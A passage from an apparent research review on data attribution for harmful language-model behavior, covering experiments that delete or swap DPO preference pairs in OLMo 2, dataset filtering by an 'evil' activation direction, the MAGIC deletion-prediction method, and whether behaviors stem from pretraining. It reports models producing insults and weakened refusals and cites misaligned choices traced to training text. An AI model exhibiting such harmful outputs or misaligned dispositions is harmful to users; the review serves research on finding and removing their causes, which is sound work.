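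They counted 378,341 preference pairs, slightly more than *mSFT* did. The portions they deleted or swapped were therefore about 0.8, 3 and 8 percent of the data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining from the checkpoint before DPO:

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
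| Influence scores | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Activation direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Deleting pairs chosen by ranking reduced the behavior more than deleting the same number at random, for every ranking and at every size, so the chosen pairs did contribute to the behavior. Deleting 3,000 pairs reduced the behavior by 54 percent when Xiao and Aranguri chose them by toxicity and by 33 percent when they chose them by activation direction. If they had used only activation direction, the cause would have seemed considerably more spread out.

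Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, from 7.63 to 4.96 percent, so part of the 78 percent reduction from swapping didn't depend on choosing the right pairs. Deleting the pairs chosen by the activation ranking left the rate 57 percent lower than deleting the same number of random pairs, and swapping them left it 67 percent lower than swapping random pairs. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a grade-school math test from 72.5 to about 68 percent, while deletion left it unchanged.

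### A necessary set or a useful ranking?

Whether Xiao and Aranguri found a small necessary set depends on how far the behavior must fall to count as "abolished". If it must fall below half its original rate, the 3,000 pairs with the highest toxicity ratings, less than 1 percent of the data, were a necessary set. If it must return to the almost zero rate before DPO, none of the deleted sets qualifies. Deleting the 27,000 pairs with the next-highest ratings did not reduce the behavior further. A small group of pairs seems to cause about half of the behavior, and the rest must come from pairs that this ranking placed lower.

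Even this is tentative, because the confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The runs with 12,000 and 30,000 random deletions had rates of 8.18 and 6.67 percent, and their intervals do not overlap. Deleting so little data at random should hardly matter, so the gap suggests that chance in training can change the rate by a percentage point or more.

Chance might also explain why the rate rose from 3.10 to 5.78 percent when Xiao and Aranguri deleted the top 30,000 pairs by influence score instead of the top 12,000. They suggest that the scores become noisy farther down the ranking. But if the additional 18,000 pairs had been no better than a random selection, deleting them should have left the rate near 3 percent. Some of those pairs may have taught the model to refuse.

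Xiao and Aranguri got the lowest rate, 1.17 percent, with a much larger deletion. They used their most successful ranking to identify the four language models whose accepted answers were most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs, then deleted every pair that contained an answer from any of them. This removed at least 92,600 pairs, about a quarter of the data, and they don't report a control that removed the same number at random. The behavior emerges gradually during DPO, so shorter training could explain some of the reduction.

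Xiao and Aranguri also didn't test whether the top-ranked pairs are sufficient to cause the behavior. Researchers could start with the dataset without the top 30,000 pairs, then add back 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 of them in separate training runs. The results would form a dose-response curve for a behavior nobody planted. The experiment would be feasible, since Xiao and Aranguri already report results from about 40 retrained models.

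A second experiment on real post-training data in *Concept Influence* supports a weaker conclusion. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67 and its average evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

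The researchers then ranked the conversations by how strongly each activated an internal direction associated with evil behavior, and trained on only the 5 percent with the lowest scores. The resulting model did as well on the conversation test as one trained on everything, and had an evil score of 0.8. This filtering is useful to a developer who wants a safer dataset, but it doesn't identify a small set of responsible examples, because it removes 95 percent of the data. The model also trained for about a twentieth as many steps, which could have limited the change. Training on a random 5 percent would show how much of the improvement came from the ranking. The original rise in the evil score was also small, less than two points out of 100.

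The ranking method was at least fast. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence scores. At those speeds, scoring the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 would take about 33 hours with the ranking method and 28 days with influence scores.

### Predicting the effect of removal

Researchers could test far more candidate sets if they could predict the result of a deletion without retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, come closest to this. They give each training example *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, which is 1 when the example is present and 0 when it is absent. If *L* is the trained model's loss on a test question, they predict the loss after deleting a set *S* as

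*L* − Σ ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ, summed over the examples in *S*

The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ measures how the final loss would change if the weight of example *i* changed slightly. Earlier methods approximate this derivative, but MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backward through every step of the training run.

In their largest test, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, with LoRA on roughly 300,000 instruction examples. They repeatedly deleted a random 1 percent of the examples, retrained the model and measured its loss on 32 exam questions. The rank correlation between their method's predictions and the actual losses averaged 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The predictions became less accurate as the deletions grew toward 20 percent of the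 data.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute for each test question as a training run does. For 120 test prompts, that would equal 360 to 600 runs, far more than Xiao and Aranguri needed. Averaging the loss over all the prompts would require only one calculation, which would give predictions for any set of deletions. But MAGIC needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so researchers would have to predict the probability of some fixed harmful answers and hope that it tracks how often the model writes harmful answers of its own.

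A more basic limitation, shared with other methods that add up individual effects, is redundancy. Suppose that *m* copies of a fact give the model a probability of 1 − 0.3^*m* of repeating it, and that the data contains ten copies. Slightly changing the weight of any one copy has almost no effect. Adding up these individual effects predicts that deleting all ten copies would lower the probability by 0.007 percentage points, but it would actually fall from almost 100 percent to zero. Randomly deleting 1 percent of the data would almost never reveal this error.

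The method also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the weights have small and regular effects on the result. Many standard recipes have to be modified to meet this condition, so a researcher studying a released model would have to retrain it with a modified recipe and check that the behavior still appears. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so their predictions apply to one specific model. To learn what usually happens, researchers would have to average over several runs. For now, MAGIC could help researchers choose which deletions to try, but they would still need to retrain to confirm that a set of examples was necessary.

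### Behaviors that may come from pretraining

Removing post-training examples can only reveal how those examples changed the model. OLMo 2 had probably learned to write insults during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then taught it to refuse requests for them, and DPO made the refusals less reliable. Deleting preference pairs from the DPO data can show which pairs weakened the refusals, but not where the model learned to write insults.

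If a model still shows a behavior after being retrained without any of the suspected post-training examples, the behavior may come from pretraining, or from post-training examples that nobody suspected. Testing the model as it was before post-training can be misleading, because a model at that stage often continues a prompt instead of answering it. A low rate of the behavior may therefore only mean that the test doesn't work on that model.

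Olmo 3 allows a better comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes how Ai2 trained several models from the same 7-billion-parameter base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. A behavior that appeared in only one model would probably come from its post-training. If every model showed the behavior, that would suggest it came from the base model, although something common to the different post-training datasets could also be the cause.

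The stages also overlap in the kinds of data they use. Near the end of pretraining, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in this data to prepare the model for post-training. Deleting a group of examples from supervised fine-tuning could therefore leave similar ones in midtraining, and the behavior might persist because of them.

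Repeating midtraining is affordable. At the speed that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter model, it would take about 3,600 H100 hours, or $7,200 at their price. Repeating all of pretraining would take about 214,000 hours and cost $430,000, too much for a series of deletions with several seeds each. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, restarts the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the public checkpoint at the end of the main pretraining phase, runs midtraining, and puts a treated model and a control through the same post-training. But this method can only test data that the model sees after the restart.

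For earlier data, researchers can pretrain smaller models from scratch. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announces five open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended for research on modest budgets. But small models may not show the behavior. Distractor-triggered compliance, for example, was much weaker in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 than in the 32-billion-parameter version.

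Tice and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that remove pretraining data to test its effect on a broad disposition. Filtering out most discussion of AI made misaligned choices less common. But they removed a whole topic instead of ranking documents, so removing a much smaller set within it might have had the same effect, and the remaining misaligned choices might come from text that has nothing to do with AI.
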